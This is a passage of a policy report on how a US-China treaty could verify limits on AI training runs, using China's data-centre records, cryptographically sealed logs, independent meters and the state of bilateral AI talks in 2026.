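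Foreign governments would therefore need evidence they could collect themselves, such as satellite images of substations and cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a single analysis which found that outsiders can detect a site with computing equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and cautions that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. At 40% of rated speed, a site of that size could complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Outside detection might therefore find a single site breaking a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but a site too small to detect could still break a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

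Deliveries are easiest to check for imported chips, because the manufacturer and its distributors have sales records outside China. For Chinese chips, a foreign government would have to estimate production. If the chips were as fast as the 910B, a 5% error in 赛格大道's estimate of 2.6 million a year would be enough to hide the whole cluster.

Inspectors could count the chips directly, but only at the sites they visited. If one of 1,000 data centres had a false entry and inspectors chose 100 at random, they would have a 10% chance of visiting it. Concentrating on the largest sites would improve the odds, but not the odds of finding a site missing from the list.

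A company could lie about what its chips are doing and still pass all four checks. It could declare all 126,000 chips, pay for the electricity, let inspectors count the machines, and falsely describe the work as answering users' questions. Its figures for capacity, power and spending would all be true.

Even this lie would have to fit some outside facts. If the chips really ran a model that used 50 billion parameters for each token, at the same 40% of rated speed, they would process about 11 trillion tokens a day. That is 8% of the volume that all of China's models handled in March 2026, and a service that size should have customers, income and internet traffic. The company might reply that its own staff or AI agents were the users, which would be much harder to check from outside. The verifier would then need trustworthy readings from the chips, access to the code, or an insider willing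 to talk.

### What Chinese law allows

The annual data survey asks technology companies for their total computing capacity, the share of their servers built for AI, and how many general-purpose large models they have. It covers firms that have at least 20 million yuan in revenue from their main business and spend at least 10% of that revenue on data research and development, so it probably includes the leading private AI developers. National and state key laboratories report owned and rented computing separately.

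The survey is less useful for companies in other industries. A carmaker with its own computing centre may have to reply, but the form it would fill in covers AI spending and the volume of training data, not computing capacity. Companies also report only once a year, by 28 February, so details of a cluster that opened in January 2026 might not reach the government until February 2027.

China's Statistics Law, which the survey rules quote, requires true and complete answers. Article 11 obliges officials to protect state and commercial secrets. Article 28 is stricter and bars anyone from passing on material that identifies a respondent or could let others infer its identity, or from using such material for anything except statistics.

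A foreign verifier therefore could not see a company's return. A Chinese regulator could not use it to enforce a training-run limit either, because enforcement is not a statistical purpose. The National Data Administration is allowed to publish totals and does so in an annual report. But a total could break the rule if it covered a small province with only one large AI developer.

Article 28 covers answers to statistical surveys, which probably do not include the daily reports that Xiamen's data centres send to the city's scheduling platform. Other laws would still restrict the release of these reports. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Exporting "important data" requires a government security assessment. The survey's glossary defines important data as data that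 could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or destroyed. The authorities could easily decide that a map of the country's AI clusters meets that definition.

Officials can also classify information under the law on state secrets, which covers defence, foreign affairs, science and the economy. Even a company's name can be secret, and military companies with secret names must enter a second, public name in the survey. A foreign official who received a data centre's customer list might therefore not recognise some of the customers.

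These laws restrict companies and employees more than they restrict the Chinese government, which can approve a transfer or write an exception into a treaty. In practice, a foreign verifier would receive only what Beijing chose to release. The laws would also make it dangerous for an engineer to report a hidden training run to a foreign government, which weakens the whistleblower layer that Baker and colleagues propose. A treaty would need to protect such people explicitly, and they would need to trust that protection.

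### Why the share of Nvidia chips is sensitive

The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Combined with customers' names, the split between domestic and Nvidia chips in Xiamen's reports could show American officials which companies might have smuggled chips. A national total would show how much China still depended on American hardware, and so how much harm further restrictions might do.

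A verifier can calculate FLOP without this split, as long as it has a reliable speed for every chip, but it needs the split to compare declared chips with deliveries. Foreign governments know far more about Nvidia's sales than about Huawei's, so China has a strong reason to withhold one of the few figures the United States could check independently.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to find out where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. It looks for methods that could be ready in about a year, and considers whether American export officials, the exporters or accredited auditors should carry them out. According to the paper, these methods could also help monitor future international agreements on AI. This overlap is a disadvantage for Beijing, because equipment installed to check a limit on training runs could also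 help Washington enforce its export controls.

The sensitivity may already be making the records less accurate. A data centre with smuggled chips has a reason to leave them out or report them as another model, even though no limit on training runs exists yet. The United States could promise not to use verification data for export enforcement, but China might not believe it. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed would work better, because software there could compare the list of declared chips with Nvidia's sales and report only whether the totals roughly agreed.

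### Three possible arrangements

A treaty could use the platforms' data in at least three ways, which differ in how much they would prove and how much China would have to reveal.

| Arrangement | What it would prove | What the verifier would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| China declares totals | That China had made a definite claim, which other evidence might contradict | The figures themselves |
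| Data centres seal their records now and open some on challenge | That nobody had changed the records since the day of sealing | That the readings were true on that day |
| Independent meters or tamper-resistant chips feed the platforms | What the metered machines had done | That no large cluster lacked a meter |

**Declared totals** would be the easiest to start. China already publishes its national AI computing capacity, but that figure is too coarse to help. The 2,185 EFLOPS it reported for June 2026 could in theory support 68 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. A list of large clusters, with their locations and speeds, would be much more useful. It wouldn't need to name customers or chipmakers, and other governments could compare it with satellite images.

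A declaration of this kind would prove nothing about any particular training run. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Still, a false list would be riskier for China than declaring nothing, because anyone who found one undeclared cluster would know the list was wrong.

**Sealed records** would let China keep the detailed data at home while making later changes detectable. The procedure could work like this:

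1. At the end of each day, a data centre adds a long random number to its usage records and puts both through a hash function, such as the one Xiamen's system already uses.
2. The data centre sends the resulting code, which is only 32 bytes long, to the foreign verifier. It keeps the records and the random number.
3. Later, the verifier challenges the records of a particular site and day.
4. The data centre shows the records and the random number to the verifier, perhaps in a guarded room. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match.

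The random number prevents the verifier from guessing the records and testing each guess against the code. Ninety days of codes from 1,000 data centres would take less than 3 MB. Data centres could also make a separate code for each customer, so that opening one customer's records would not expose other customers' records.

With the codes, anyone who wanted to falsify a record would have to do so the same day, without knowing which records the verifier would later choose or what a satellite or a defector might reveal. The original readings could still be false, because the codes could not be used to check them. Codes created after a dispute had begun would not be reliable for past months, so it would make sense to start creating them before any limit was in force. Data centres would also have to keep the original records for as long as the verifier could challenge them.

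China might refuse a challenge for an innocent reason, for example because the site also did military work, so a refusal would be suspicious but not proof of a violation. The agreement would need to set the number of challenges and the consequences of refusing one.

Dong, a Chinese researcher, supports a similar idea in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that AI systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that others besides developers can hold these records. Dong also argues that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (its parameters) or data. The same methods could in principle prove, without revealing any customer's records, that no customer's chip-hours exceeded a ceiling, though the proof would still depend on the accuracy of the figures that went into it.

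**Independent meters** are the only one of the three arrangements that could show what the chips had done. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, the hardware engineering firm that wrote the paper, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that records network traffic and repeats parts of the work to check it. The start-up Lucid Computing has a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo hopes to make it possible to prove, among other things, that certain chips only run models and don't train them. This would expose the mislabelled cluster that could pass the other checks.

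Both companies stand to gain if governments buy such equipment, and their pilots are far smaller than a cluster of 126,000 chips, which would fill nearly 16,000 eight-chip servers. The choice of manufacturer is also a problem, because China might suspect an American meter of spying and the United States might suspect a Chinese one of giving false readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to avoid this problem by recording the data that enter and leave a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Tamper-resistant chips would face the same suspicions, and no one has yet solved the problem of protecting them from a state that owns them.

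*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report by participants at a workshop on verification equipment, warns that the equipment must not give attackers new ways into a data centre, and that both sides would need strong physical security.

If the meters sent their readings to the existing platforms, which already have lists of machines and customers, officials could compare each meter with the data centre's own report. A verifier might therefore learn a lot from a few hundred meters that inspectors moved between sites at random. If the reports matched the meters at those sites, the verifier would have more reason to believe the reports from other sites, as long as operators could not predict where the meters would go next.

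Sealing seems the best of the three to start with, because it is cheap and reveals almost nothing until someone makes a challenge. It would become more useful later if some of the readings that data centres sealed came from meters.

### A joint Chinese and Western paper

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that works on international AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The paper draws lessons from past cooperation and examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. One such claim would be that no developer in China used more than 10^26 FLOP on one model.

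The paper describes three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary. Judging by the names, inspections of platform records would belong to oversight, sealed records to proof, and meters to infrastructure. The abstract mentions neither data centre records nor China's scheduling platforms. According to the abstract, the mechanisms are not equally mature, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and industry.

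Amodo points to a helpful precedent from nuclear testing, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the two governments disagreed about how well they could measure the size of a test from far away. A limit on training runs would raise a similar question, and the countries could likewise begin by measuring one declared training run in each country with both sides' equipment.

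In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) also consider verification research a suitable area for cooperation, but warn that joint work can expose sensitive information. They examined research cooperation, which is much easier to agree on than access to a rival's data centres.

### The state of the talks

American and Chinese officials had little to build on. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) points to a November 2024 agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control, but that was a statement of principle with no way to check it. The two governments held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then no more for two years, as Xiao Qian (肖茜, 2026) of Tsinghua University noted. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to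 resume the dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned before the talks began that worries about intent, access, verification and security could easily disrupt them.

The first new exchange took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". In a report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

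Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail before the next meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing models and warn each other directly about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

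Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance reported. Bessent said afterwards that they also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By early December, neither government seemed to have published an account of the November AI dialogue itself.

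These announcements don't mention computing data, access to data centres or a limit on training runs. The incident channel would be a poor substitute for verification because it carries warnings after something has gone wrong, and a verifier needs regular reports while everything seems normal. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, by contrast, makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other.

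If the talks turned to usage records, China would presumably ask for American records in return. The United States seems to have no national platform like China's. Its cloud companies hold detailed data on their customers, but Washington would first have to make them report it in a common form.
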